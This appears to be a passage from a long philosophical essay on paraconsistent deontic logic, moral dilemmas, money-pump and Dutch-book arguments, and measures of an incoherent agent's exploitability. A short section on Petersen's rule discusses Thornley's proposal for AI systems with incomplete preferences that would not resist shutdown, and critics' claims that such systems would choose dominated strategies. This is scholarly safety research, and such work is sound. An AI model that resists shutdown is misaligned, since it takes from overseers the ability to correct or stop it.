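| false | both | true | false | both |
| false | false | true | false | false |

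An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are, where "at least true" means "true" or "both". Disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not-A" to "B", is therefore invalid. In the sixth row, A is both and B is false, so "A or B" and "not-A" are at least true but B is not. The classical proof of explosion depends on this inference, which fails in LP because A and not-A can both be true.

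Mishra and Sarma apply a deontic version of LP to Arjuna, a warrior in the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. As a battle is about to begin, he ought to kill the enemy, because they have taken the kingdom unjustly, and he ought not to kill them, because they include his teachers, elders and relatives. In this logic, "A is obligatory" is only true if A is only true in every ideal world, only false if A is only false in some ideal world, and both true and false otherwise.

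Arjuna's two obligations can both hold only if "Arjuna kills the enemy" is a glut in every ideal world. Each obligation then has the value "both". An unrelated statement, such as "Arjuna burns his tent", can still be false in all those worlds, so burning it need not be obligatory. The logic therefore avoids deontic explosion even though it keeps aggregation.

But this is a strange picture of what Arjuna ought to do, because in every ideal world he both kills his teachers and does not, and it is hard to imagine what he would be doing. Since each obligation has the value "both", it is also false that he ought to kill them and false that he ought not to. People who feel torn between two duties usually think that both are real, without thinking that each is also unreal.

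Giving up disjunctive syllogism also seriously weakens everyday reasoning. Suppose a manager knows that either the nurse or the pharmacist changed a patient's dose, and that the nurse did not. In LP he cannot conclude that the pharmacist did. The same inference fails in Smith's case. If "Smith fights" is a glut in every ideal world and "Smith serves" is false in all of them, both of his obligations hold but he is not obliged to serve.

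Mishra and Sarma's logic also blocks a common way of testing moral principles. Suppose someone accepts that if a certain principle is true, then it is wrong to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, but she is sure that this lie is not wrong. She would normally reject the principle. In this logic she can't, because "the lie is wrong" might be a glut, both true and false, while the principle is only true. This form of argument, from "if A then B" and "not-B" to "not-A", is valid in some other paraconsistent logics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relevant logics, which require premises to bear on their conclusions, can keep it by defining "if" differently.

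A more general remedy is to assume that statements are not gluts unless the premises require it. Priest later proposed a version of LP that considers only the valuations with as few gluts as possible. The manager's two premises can both be true without gluts only if the pharmacist changed the dose. He can therefore ignore the valuation in which the nurse both did and did not change it, and blame the pharmacist. If he then accepts a record showing that the nurse did change it, his premises about her contradict each other. Every valuation that makes his premises at least true now contains a glut, and in some of them the pharmacist is innocent, so he must withdraw his accusation.

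*A paraconsistent multi-agent framework for dealing with normative conflicts* extends this idea to norms with an adaptive logic. The logic interprets norms "as consistently as possible", including those that conflict because they apply to different people or groups. A reasoner who uses such a logic gives up classical inferences only around a conflict, where she has reason to distrust them.

In the logics of Newton da Costa, who pioneered paraconsistent logic in Brazil, a contradiction implies everything only if it concerns a statement marked as behaving consistently. In his first system, the mark on A means "not both A and not-A", while later "logics of formal inconsistency" treat it as a basic symbol. Coniglio and Peron apply the idea to obligations, so that a conflict makes everything obligatory only if the act is marked. *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas* (Vaz and Maruchi,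 2025) interprets the mark as meaning that the situation is not a dilemma. The doctor could mark her duty to wash her hands and leave her two promises unmarked. But she has to decide where to put the marks, whereas an adaptive logic locates the conflicts for her.

### Are dilemmas true contradictions?

A person can use a logic that allows gluts without believing that there are any. She may know that her beliefs contain a mistake and want to reason sensibly until she finds it. Priest makes the stronger claim that some contradictions are true, a view known as dialetheism.

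Helen Bohse argues in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas* (2005) that a moral dilemma is a situation in which a contradiction is both true and false. She thinks we can neither deny that dilemmas exist nor give up the principles that turn them into contradictions, because the belief in dilemmas and the principles both rest on intuitions at the foundation of morality.

One of her examples concerns identical conjoined twins who will both die unless surgeons separate them. Only one can survive the operation. The surgeons seemingly ought to save the twin on the left, since otherwise both will die. But it also seems wrong to let the twin on the right die instead, so by the same reasoning they ought not to save the twin on the left.

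This is terrible, but not yet a contradiction. "They ought to save her" contradicts "it is not the case that they ought to save her", which differs in meaning from "they ought not to save her".

As with the doctor's promises, deriving a contradiction requires a further principle. Vaz and Maruchi use D in one derivation and aggregation with "ought implies can" in the other, as Goble does. Aggregation holds in the logic they favour, and they think that someone who adds "ought implies can" to it and accepts real dilemmas should also accept true contradictions. Someone who rejects D and unrestricted aggregation doesn't have this reason to accept them.

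The dispute therefore depends on whether those principles are more certain than the claim that no contradiction is true. Bohse is right that the principles are intuitive. If a nurse ought to check a patient's pulse and ought to change his dressing, we agree that she ought to do both, and it would be odd to add that she ought not to check his pulse. But these intuitions come mostly from situations without a conflict, so they are poor evidence about dilemmas, the only situations in which D could fail.

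Rejecting D is also a smaller concession than accepting true contradictions. It means accepting that an act can sometimes be both obligatory and forbidden, which people in dilemmas already say about their own situation. Accepting true contradictions means giving up disjunctive syllogism as a universally valid rule, even if a default assumption of consistency restores most of its uses. The twins case is therefore a good reason to doubt D, but only a weak reason to believe in true contradictions.

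Inconsistent laws are a better candidate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of Priest's in which one law denies the right to vote to anyone who is not Caucasian, and another grants it to all landowners. Phil is not Caucasian and owns a farm, so one law gives him a right that the other denies. The contradiction therefore does not depend on D or aggregation. One could still reply that Phil has the right under one law and lacks it under the other, and that a judge must settle whether he has it at all.

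Meheus and colleagues acknowledge that their logic cannot handle a plain contradiction such as "A is obligatory, and A is not obligatory", which they say requires a paraconsistent treatment of "not". The hospital adviser's two beliefs about cost also contradict each other outright, so no rule about combining obligations will make them consistent. She could reason from consistent subsets of her beliefs or use a logic that allows gluts. Neither would require her to think that both beliefs are true, and the simplest explanation is that one of them is false.

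### Which promise to keep

The doctor now has several ways to avoid concluding that she ought to poison the tea, but none of them settles whom she should sit with tonight. In P, it follows that she ought to sit with Mr Shah and that she ought to sit with Mrs Cole. In the deontic version of LP, both claims are true, but each is also false. If she accepts only what follows from every maximal consistent subset, she can conclude only that she ought to sit with one or the other.

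Goble considers the view that when two reasons conflict and neither is stronger, each defeats the other, and the only obligation left is to do one thing or the other. On the account of reasons he examines, the two reasons do defeat each other, but the obligation to do one or the other doesn't follow unless one adds a principle specifically to produce it. Taken literally, that account would permit the doctor to do neither.

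In the *Mahabharata*, Krishna answers Arjuna by distinguishing duties in ordinary situations from duties in extraordinary ones. Arjuna should normally spare his elders, but in a war he should fight the enemy, whoever they are. Mishra and Sarma say that their logic cannot yet represent this advice, and they suggest making it sensitive to context. That change might let the logic represent Krishna's distinction, but it would not show that war cancels a man's duty to spare his teachers, which is the moral claim Arjuna needed to assess.

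Logicians can also let some obligations outrank others, and Meheus and colleagues mention logics related to theirs that do so. In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, van Berkel and Straßer (2025) developed a calculus that represents conflicts as arguments attacking one another. It covers dilemmas as well as clashes between general and more specific rules. With such a system, the doctor could work out what follows if Mr Shah's claim is the stronger one, but she would still have to judge whether it is.

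Matchett argues in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation* that even the most sophisticated deontic logic will leave out much of everyday moral reasoning. The doctor's reasoning, for example, includes finding out that Mrs Cole's son can be at the hospital by ten, while Mr Shah's family are abroad and cannot come before morning. She has good reason to sit with Mr Shah, and she should telephone Mrs Cole's son first.

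## Money pumps and sure losses

A logic without explosion keeps the doctor from concluding that she ought to poison the tea, but she can still make choices that are bad by her own standards. Philosophers and economists have long argued that incoherent people will make such choices, usually by describing a trader who could take their money. Different kinds of incoherence expose a person to quite different risks, though writers often treat these arguments as a case against incoherence in general.

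| Failing | Example | What it exposes her to |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory beliefs | She accepts 100 principles and believes that one of them is wrong | No sure loss, if her credences are coherent |
| Credences that differ between fragments | She is 0.7 confident on the ward that a drug works, and 0.5 confident in the budget meeting | A Dutch book, if someone can bet with her in both places |
| Incomplete preferences | She cannot rank a hospice against a vaccine programme | A money pump that her preferences allow but may not require |
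| Cyclic preferences | She prefers a hospice to a vaccine, a vaccine to a scanner, and a scanner to the hospice | A money pump that her preferences require |

### Betting on a contradiction

The woman described earlier accepts 100 independent moral principles, is 95 per cent confident of each, and believes that at least one is wrong. If somebody could settle bets about morality, then by her own credences a ticket that pays £1 if a given principle is right would be worth 95p, and a ticket that pays £1 if any of them is wrong would be worth about 99p. At these prices, all 101 tickets would cost her about £96. She would collect £100 if every principle were right, £96 if five were wrong, and £81 if twenty were wrong. She could win or lose, so this is not a Dutch book. Nobody can construct one against her, because her credences obey the probability axioms.

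If she treated every principle as certain, she would pay £100 for the tickets on the principles and still pay 99p for the ticket on at least one of them being mistaken. Together the tickets can never pay more than £100, because the last one pays only if at least one of the others does not. She would therefore lose at least 99p, whatever the truth about morality.

The doctor whose credences about an unconscious patient's pain add up to 1.01 also faces a sure loss. She would pay £60 for a bet that pays £100 if he feels pain and £41 for a bet that pays £100 if he does not. Exactly one bet will pay, so she loses £1. The loss is bigger in an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where someone gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. With the same £100 bets, that person would pay £130 to receive £100. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson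 2022) classes Dutch books as money pumps directed at credences and cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey as a source of the idea.

### One bet at two prices

A divided mind can lose money this way even if every fragment obeys the axioms. Suppose the hospital adviser's confidence that a new drug will pass its trial is 0.7 on the ward and 0.5 in the budget meeting. A bookmaker charges her £70 on the ward for a bet that pays £100 if the drug passes. He then buys the bet back from her in the meeting for £50.

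| Result of the trial | Bet she bought for £70 | Bet she sold for £50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug passes | £30 gain | £50 loss | £20 loss |
| The drug fails | £70 loss | £50 gain | £20 loss |

At these prices she has no reason to bet, since her credences make each bet fair but not favourable. The bookmaker can make both bets attractive by charging £69 and paying £51, and she still loses £18.

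She can change her price without being incoherent. If she bought the bet for £70, read a disappointing report and sold it for £50, she would lose the same £20. But nobody could have counted on that loss in advance, because the report might have been encouraging.

It is less clear that the Dutch book shows she is irrational. Gustafsson accepts a money-pump argument only if the agent knows the whole scheme in advance, since anyone can lose to a trader who knows more. The bookmaker knows both of her prices, while she has only one in mind at a time. She may simply have forgotten, like Watson, who nearly bought a £5 bet he could not win. If a colleague tells her both prices in one conversation and she goes ahead anyway, she no longer has that excuse.

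The bookmaker also needs both fragments to cover the same claim or logically related claims, so he cannot exploit coherent fragments that have no subject in common.

### Two prices for a life

The adviser can also suffer a loss when no bookmaker is involved. Suppose that on the ward she approves any treatment costing up to £2 million per life saved, but in budget meetings she funds only projects that cost less than £200,000 per life saved. This year she approves a £2 million treatment that saves one patient and rejects a project that would save ten people for the same sum. Spending the money on the project instead would save ten lives rather than one.

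This is an instance of Yudkowsky's argument for a single price per life, which he qualifies in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A project may be a bargain and still cost more than she has left. Her choices may also fit many prices. If she accepts everything under £500,000 per life, rejects everything over £600,000, and is offered nothing in between, any price in that range fits. So the adviser's two limits do no harm in a year when no option costs between £200,000 and £2 million per life.

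She might object that she doesn't value all lives equally. Yudkowsky answers this with an example about fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing, however much she values oranges. If the apples were old people whom a hospital could save and the oranges were children, three old people would die without any benefit to a child.

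The adviser's better defence is that spending the £2 million also keeps faith with the patient in front of her. But she gave up nine further lives for this, so she must value keeping faith at least as much as the lives of nine strangers. She can hold that view coherently, and use it to explain what she does on the ward, as long as she is ready to defend it in the budget meeting too.

### The dean's three contracts

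The classic money pump exploits cyclic preferences. Gustafsson retells a story that Donald Davidson and two colleagues published in 1955. A university has offered a man a full professorship at $5,000 a year. He would prefer to be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps he has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

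The health official's preferences may run in a circle because she is following public opinion, not because she is confused. Suppose a third of the public rank the options, from best to worst, as hospice, vaccine, scanner; another third as vaccine, scanner, hospice; and the rest as scanner, hospice, vaccine. Then two thirds of the public share each of her preferences: hospice over vaccine, vaccine over scanner, and scanner over hospice.

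Some moral cycles are harder to explain away. Many people think a world with many excellent lives is better than a much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. They also think that adding people whose lives are just worth living does not make a world worse, and may make it better. But if we add enough such people to the first world, the result can seem worse than the second, where the same people have more total well-being and share it more equally. Gustafsson notes that many people's preferences among these three worlds form a cycle.

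*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) distinguishes the claim that someone with cyclic preferences can be exploited from the claim that this makes him irrational. Philosophers have disputed both. Mongin adds that the money pump does not cover every failure of transitivity, the rule that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. For example, a coffee drinker may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she cannot taste the difference, but prefer three lumps to one. Her preferences are intransitive, but they do not form a cycle in which she prefers each option to the next.

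### Seeing the offers in advance

The dean succeeds partly because the professor never looks beyond the next swap. Suppose the professor knows that there will be exactly three offers and that only the last will cost him money, $20. He can then reason backwards. If he reached the associate post, he would pay to return to the full professorship, so taking it would leave him a full professor with $20 less. He likes that less than being an assistant professor. He therefore takes the assistant post, refuses the associate post, and pays nothing.

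Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump that works on someone who reasons in this way. The dean announces the whole plan at the start:

1. For $20, the dean will leave the professor's contract alone.
2. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post for nothing.
3. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer him the assistant post for nothing, and then stop.

At the last offer the professor would take the assistant post. If he refused the associate post, he would therefore end up with the assistant one, which he likes less, so he would take the associate post. If he refuses to pay, then, he will become an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so he pays. He could have kept the same contract for nothing by saying no three times. By adding further offers, each slightly cheaper than the one before, the dean could get more than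 $1,000,000 out of him.

This version also meets a technical objection to reasoning backwards. Someone who has just made an irrational choice has less reason to trust himself to choose rationally next time, so it is unclear what he should predict at that stage. Here the choice he has reason to make comes first and ends the sequence of choices, so for the argument to work, he has to trust himself only while he has made no mistake.

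Gustafsson builds a general argument on this pump. In plain words, its premises are:

1. If someone prefers X to Y, there is some small cost he would accept to get X instead of Y.
2. At each stage, only the options still open to him bear on what it is rational to choose.
3. A rational person predicts his later choices and takes them into account, as long as he has made no irrational choice.
4. Someone with cyclic preferences could face the dean's announced plan.
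5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept by refusing every offer.
6. If certain preferences would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The first four premises imply that a person with cyclic preferences could face a situation in which he would pay for what he already had. According to the fifth, paying would be irrational. According to the sixth, people with such preferences are irrational even if they never face that situation.

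### Other ways of planning

A defender of cyclic preferences can reject the third premise and propose another way to plan. Gustafsson considers several such ways, which differ in how much an agent takes its later choices into account.

| Way of planning | How the agent chooses | Result with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | It treats each choice as if it were the only one | It pays in the original scheme |
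| Naive | It picks a good plan and starts on it, without asking whether it will carry it out | It may pay in the original scheme |
| Backward induction | It predicts its later choices and works back from them | It escapes the original three offers but pays in the announced plan |
| Self-regulating | It avoids steps that could lead to an outcome it would reject in a direct choice among all the plans | It refuses to pay in the announced plan |
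| Resolute | It keeps to its original plan even when it would otherwise prefer to depart from it | It keeps its contract and its money |

Gustafsson replies to self-regulation that, by the backward argument, refusing is still irrational for someone with those preferences. He also constructs a scheme with lotteries in which every option leads to something the agent would reject in a direct choice, so the agent cannot avoid such options and ends up paying.

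Gustafsson thinks resoluteness looks attractive only while its details are vague. If the professor plans to refuse every offer and then turns down the assistant post while still preferring it, he acts against his own preferences, which already include everything he cares about. If making the plan changes his preferences, he avoids the pump because his preferences are no longer cyclic. The professor might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks that would be irrational, since the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

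This seems right about contracts, but a moral agent often has good reason to care how she reached an outcome. A doctor who sits with Mr Shah after promising to do so is in a different position from one who never promised. Someone can defend an apparent cycle of preferences by describing the options in more detail. A man might prefer staying at home to going to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefer mountaineering to staying at home because refusing to go mountaineering would be cowardly. "Staying at home" then covers two outcomes, only one of which involves cowardice, so his preferences need not contain a cycle.

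If any difference made two outcomes distinct, no choice could be inconsistent with another. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. This rule is sensible, but applying it may require a moral judgement, because we cannot tell whether someone has paid for nothing until we know which differences are worth caring about.

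The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. But the adviser prefers the sepsis team to one patient's treatment in the budget meeting, and the treatment to the team on the ward. Suppose an agency charges £1,000 to book the team and £1,000 to cancel it. She books the team in the meeting on Monday and cancels it on the ward on Tuesday, which leaves the hospital where it started but £2,000 poorer. This happens even though her preferences contain no cycle in either setting and the agency never set out to exploit her.

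Two managers with opposite aims could waste money in the same way without either being irrational. Gustafsson makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each act sensibly and both do worse than they could have done together. Their preferences differ, so their joint loss is not a model for a single agent with fixed preferences. The adviser is somewhere between two people and a single agent. She could avoid the loss by remembering on Monday what she will do on Tuesday, but someone with fragmented beliefs is unlikely to have that in mind.

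### A hospice with one bed fewer

Incomplete preferences lead to a weaker kind of pump. Suppose an official has funding for a hospice with 20 beds and cannot rank it against a vaccine programme. A hospice with 19 beds would be worse, but she could not rank that against the vaccine programme either. Someone offers to swap the hospice for the vaccines, and she accepts. He then offers to swap the vaccines for a hospice with 19 beds, and she accepts again. She has lost a bed she could have kept, although she never accepted an option that she ranked below the one she gave up.

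The official didn't have to accept either offer. A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences rationally require it to go along at every step, and non-forcing if no step is irrational but at least one is optional. The dean's announced plan is forcing. The hospice scheme is non-forcing, so the trader can't rely on it to make money, because the official may keep the vaccines and leave the trader with the hospice.

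Gustafsson tries to construct a forcing pump. He begins by arguing that the official should have refused the first swap:

1. Ending up with 19 beds when she could have kept 20 is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices in it must be, unless her credences or preferences were irrational to begin with.
3. Her second choice was not irrational, because the 20-bed hospice was no longer available and she had no preference between the vaccines and the 19-bed one.
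4. Therefore her first choice was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person actually does later. So the first choice would have been irrational even if she had then kept the vaccines.

He concludes that she should not give up an option for a later choice that might rationally leave her with a worse version of it and cannot leave her with anything she prefers. This rule of precaution protects her from the two swaps, but it gets her into trouble if someone announces that he will make four offers in turn and will stop when she accepts one:

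1. A hospice with 19 beds.
2. A hospice with 18 beds.
3. Vaccines for 1,000 children.
4. Vaccines for 990 children.

At the fourth offer, she might rationally keep the 20-bed hospice or take vaccines for 990 children. Refusing the third offer, vaccines for 1,000 children, could therefore leave her with vaccines for only 990, and could not lead to anything she prefers to vaccines for 1,000, so precaution requires her to accept it. At the second offer, she is in effect choosing between 18 beds and vaccines for 1,000 children, and may rationally choose either. Refusing the first offer, a 19-bed hospice, could therefore leave her with 18 beds, and could not lead to anything she prefers to 19. So she accepts the first offer and loses a bed without gaining anything, although she could have kept all 20 by refusing every offer.

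### Remembering what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited by either scheme. He proposes a policy of never choosing an option the agent ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up the 20-bed hospice, the official won't take the 19-bed one. In the longer scheme, she won't accept vaccines for 990 children after refusing them for 1,000, or 18 beds after refusing 19. She can therefore refuse the first offer, knowing she will end up with either the full hospice or the better vaccine programme.

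Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between B and C. If it ranks B below A, the policy requires it to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it ranked C below B. But then it would rank both below A, and an agent that could see ahead would not have given up A for a choice between them.

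Gustafsson had considered a similar proposal, on which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that this would block his money pump if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. Once the 20-bed hospice is gone, its loss is a sunk cost and the official has no preference between the vaccines and 19 beds, so it is hard to see why taking the beds would be irrational.

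The official can still follow Thornley's policy even if rationality doesn't require her to. She may have no reason to care about the lost hospice itself, yet have good reason to adopt a rule that prevents such losses and has no drawback for her. Gustafsson's argument for precaution implies that she would be irrational to accept the vaccines even if she were certain she would then keep them. That is hard to believe, especially since accepting them would not have been wrong if no other offer had followed. The argument's weak point is its assumption that what she has already turned down is irrelevant to her choice.

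Thornley also concludes that there are no "coherence theorems" of the kind that writers on AI safety, including Yudkowsky, often cite. Such a theorem would show that any agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another it could have followed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms about lotteries, but their theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

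Critics reply that every theorem has assumptions, that an informal summary need not list them all, and that it is easy to prove that cyclic preferences lead to losses. But some of them share his doubts about completeness, so this part of the dispute is mainly about what should be called a "coherence theorem". Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility theory assume completeness, but his argument against cycles does not.

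### Petersen's rule

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from his proposal for AI systems that would not resist being shut down. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that such preferences would lead a system to choose dominated strategies. Petersen (2023) argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that they need not, and sets out a choice rule that prevents it.

The rule adapts Strong Maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent discards every option it ranks below another, and then any remaining option it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only Suzumura consistent. This means they contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least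 one of them to the next.

Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent chooses a currently acceptable plan that it did not previously rank below another available plan. When the official has the vaccines, she can acceptably keep them or take 19 beds instead. But at the start she ranked the plan that ends with 19 beds below the plan of keeping 20, so the rule excludes taking the 19 beds. The condition only narrows the choice among acceptable plans, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less.

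He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. An opportunistic agent meets a higher standard, because non-forcing pumps don't work on it either, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His results depend on how the agent plans:

| Way of planning | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with Strong Maximality | Unexploitable | No uncertainty about what choices lead to |
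| Naive, with Petersen's rule | Opportunistic | No uncertainty, or uncertainty in which the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Backward induction, with Petersen's rule | Opportunistic | With or without uncertainty, and without the restriction on plans |
| Resolute | Opportunistic | With or without uncertainty, because the agent never leaves its original plan |

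In all these cases the agent's preferences must be Suzumura consistent. Petersen also assumes precise credences and, for some results, preferences that do not change over time. When the agent reasons backwards and more than one choice is acceptable at some stage, it works out what follows from each and picks the result it likes best from the start. Bradley's original rule would not be enough here. The guarantees also weaken if the agent faces choices it did not know were possible, but an agent with complete preferences can make mistakes for that reason too.

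Petersen's results are compatible with Gustafsson's, because the forcing pump against incompleteness depends on a rule of precaution that Petersen's agents do not follow. By taking account of the options already turned down, the official can leave the hospice and the vaccines unranked without risking the loss of a bed. Whether choosing this way would gradually lead an agent to complete its preferences is a separate question.

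The adviser has to remember what she has turned down, which is harder if her beliefs are fragmented. Suppose she gives up the 20-bed hospice in a budget meeting, then hears about the 19-bed one on the ward, where the first decision does not come to mind. She can then end up with one bed fewer without acting against her preferences in either place. A written record of rejected options would protect her and would be much easier to keep than a complete ranking of everything a hospital might do.

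### Irrational or unlucky

Most people with incoherent preferences never meet anyone like the dean. According to Gustafsson, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it unlikely that it will ever meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson replies that there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether a person is rational should not depend on who happens to be trying to exploit him. On this view, a pump that could work on him is enough to show that something is wrong with his preferences.

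The possibility of a money pump is a good reason to call cyclic preferences defective, even if no one is around to exploit them. But a limited reasoner may reasonably fix other problems first. In deciding what to fix, she should consider how likely she is to meet an exploiter and how much she could lose. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the related point that being open to exploitation gives a machine a reason to become more coherent but doesn't ensure that it will.

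Some losses do not show irrationality. Suppose a benefactor gives someone another pound every time she asks, but takes it all back and fines her if she never stops asking. Even if her preferences are faultless, she is bound to miss out on money, because whenever she stops, she could have gained another pound by asking once more. Gustafsson therefore does not count passing up a sure gain as a sign of irrationality. His argument relies only on cases where someone pays an exploiter for something she could have kept for free.

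By that standard, the adviser's two prices for a life are not a money pump, because no exploiter takes anything from her. But she fails to save nine people, which is worse than losing £20 to a bookmaker if every life counts equally. This loss doesn't depend on anyone trying to trick her. It happens whenever she pays a high price to save a life in one room and refuses to save lives for less in the other.

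Her separate domains are therefore most at risk where they share a budget or involve predictions about the same events. She can keep her contradictory beliefs about whether all her principles are right, and she can leave the hospice and the vaccines unranked if she keeps a record of what she has refused. Before the next budget meeting, she should either make her two prices match or find a difference between the cases and be willing to defend it to the people who go untreated.

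## How much an incoherent agent loses

How much an incoherent agent loses depends on how badly her attitudes fit together and on what an opponent can find out. The hospital adviser lost £20 to a bookmaker because her confidence in a drug was 0.7 on the ward and 0.5 in the budget meeting. If the two figures had been 0.61 and 0.6, she would have lost £1. If the bookmaker had met her only on the ward, he could not have been sure of winning anything.

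### An opponent who checks two judgements at a time

Suppose the chair of a hospital inquiry hears accounts from a surgeon, a nurse and a porter. She is certain that exactly one of the surgeon and the nurse is telling the truth, and she is certain of the same about the nurse and the porter, and about the surgeon and the porter. Any two of these judgements can be true together, but all three cannot. If the first two are true, the surgeon and the porter are either both telling the truth or both not, so the third is false.

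Because she is certain of each judgement, she would pay £1 for a ticket that returns £1 if that judgement is true. The three tickets cost her £3. Two tickets pay if one account differs from the other two, and none pays if all three accounts are true or all are false, so she gets back at most £2 and loses at least £1.

Suppose every pair of an agent's judgements is coherent, but three of them together are not. She is coherent relative to an opponent who examines her judgements two at a time, because he finds nothing to exploit, but incoherent relative to one who can combine all three.

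Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, makes this idea exact. Suppose a trader can combine at most k claims in one set of bets, can use only groups of claims linked by known rules of inference, and can trade tickets with a total face value of £1. An agent's exploitability at level k is the most that such a trader can be certain of winning. Dragonevskiy proves that it equals the agent's largest violation of a "k-local" constraint:

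exploitability at level k = max over S of [ min over p of ( max over A in S of |q(A) − p(A)| ) ]

Here q is the agent's credence function, S is any permitted group of up to k claims, and p is any coherent set of credences in the claims in S. For each group, we find the coherent credences closest to the agent's and note the largest gap on any one claim. We then take the largest of these gaps across all permitted groups.

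The chair's exploitability is zero at level 2. At level 3, the closest coherent credences are 2/3 in each judgement, so the gap is 1/3. A trader who sells her a third of each ticket is certain to win 33p.

Exploitability never falls as k rises, and when k covers every claim, an agent with zero exploitability is coherent in the ordinary sense. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, but for a fixed k the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of claims. The size of that power matters in practice because 100 principles form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but about 17 trillion groups of ten.

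The formula also implies that a contradiction spread over more claims, and so better hidden, loses the agent less per pound staked. Suppose someone is certain of n claims that cannot all be true, though any n − 1 of them can. With £1 staked in total, the trader's sure gain is £1/n, which is 50p for two claims and 33p for three. The woman who treated all 100 of her moral principles as certain could lose 99p on 101 tickets of £1 each. If the total stake were limited to £1, the trader would still have to bet on all 101 claims and would win just under a penny.

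Small errors that pass a local check can add up over a long argument, but the total grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose a reasoner starts from a premise she is 95 per cent sure of and takes ten steps. Each step adds one premise she is at least 98 per cent sure of, and leaves her at most one percentage point less confident than the probability axioms require. Her doubt then grows by at most three points a step, so she ends at least 65 per cent confident of the conclusion. Dragonevskiy derives this limit from a theorem by the logician Ernest Adams.

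### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the logical induction criterion, a standard for reasoners who go on thinking indefinitely. It applies to a reasoner that sets a price on logical and mathematical sentences every day while it continues to prove new theorems. The reasoner's opponents are efficiently computable traders, programs whose running time each day is bounded by a fixed power of the number of days so far.

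We judge a trader's success by valuing its holdings under every assignment of truth values that the proofs found so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if the worth of its holdings, over all days and all these assignments, is bounded below but not above. A reasoner meets the criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

The criterion allows finite losses. If the inquiry chair met it, she might lose £1 on the witnesses today and another £1 on a similar case tomorrow, but no efficient strategy could profit from the pattern without limit. Some tolerance is unavoidable because, as *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out, no computable function gives probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, so computable credences are always vulnerable to some Dutch book.

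Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet their logical induction criterion, and that its credences become coherent in the limit. A reasoner can therefore lack full coherence and still have a standard to meet. But a guarantee about the limit doesn't usefully bound how much a person loses during one career. The guarantee also relies on proofs to rule out possibilities, and proofs settle few moral disagreements.

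### Why a partial repair can pay

If no real person can be fully coherent, does anyone gain by getting closer? De Bona and Staffel (2021) discuss a way to measure this in *Updating Incoherent Credences*. If each bet has a maximum stake of £1, the largest sure loss equals the sum of the gaps between a person's credences and the nearest coherent ones. The chair's three gaps of 1/3 add up to the £1 she loses.

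The table shows what happens if she becomes less certain of all three judgements. The last two columns give her total squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy that adds up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the judgement is true, or from 0 if it is false.

| Credence in each judgement | Cost of the three tickets | Sure loss | Error if two judgements are true | Error if none is true |
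|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3.00 | £1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | £2.70 | £0.70 | 0.83 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | £2.40 | £0.40 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| 2/3 | £2.00 | none | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Each step lowers her sure loss and makes her more accurate, whichever witnesses were lying. She benefits even if she stops at 0.8 and stays incoherent.

Other repairs can make her less accurate. Suppose she stays certain of the first two judgements and drops her credence in the third to zero. She is now coherent, so nobody can construct a Dutch book against her. But if the third judgement turns out to be true, her error rises from 1 to 2. Someone who restores coherence by abandoning one of her moral principles at random takes the same risk. Until she has evidence about which principle is wrong, she does better to hold all of them a little less firmly.

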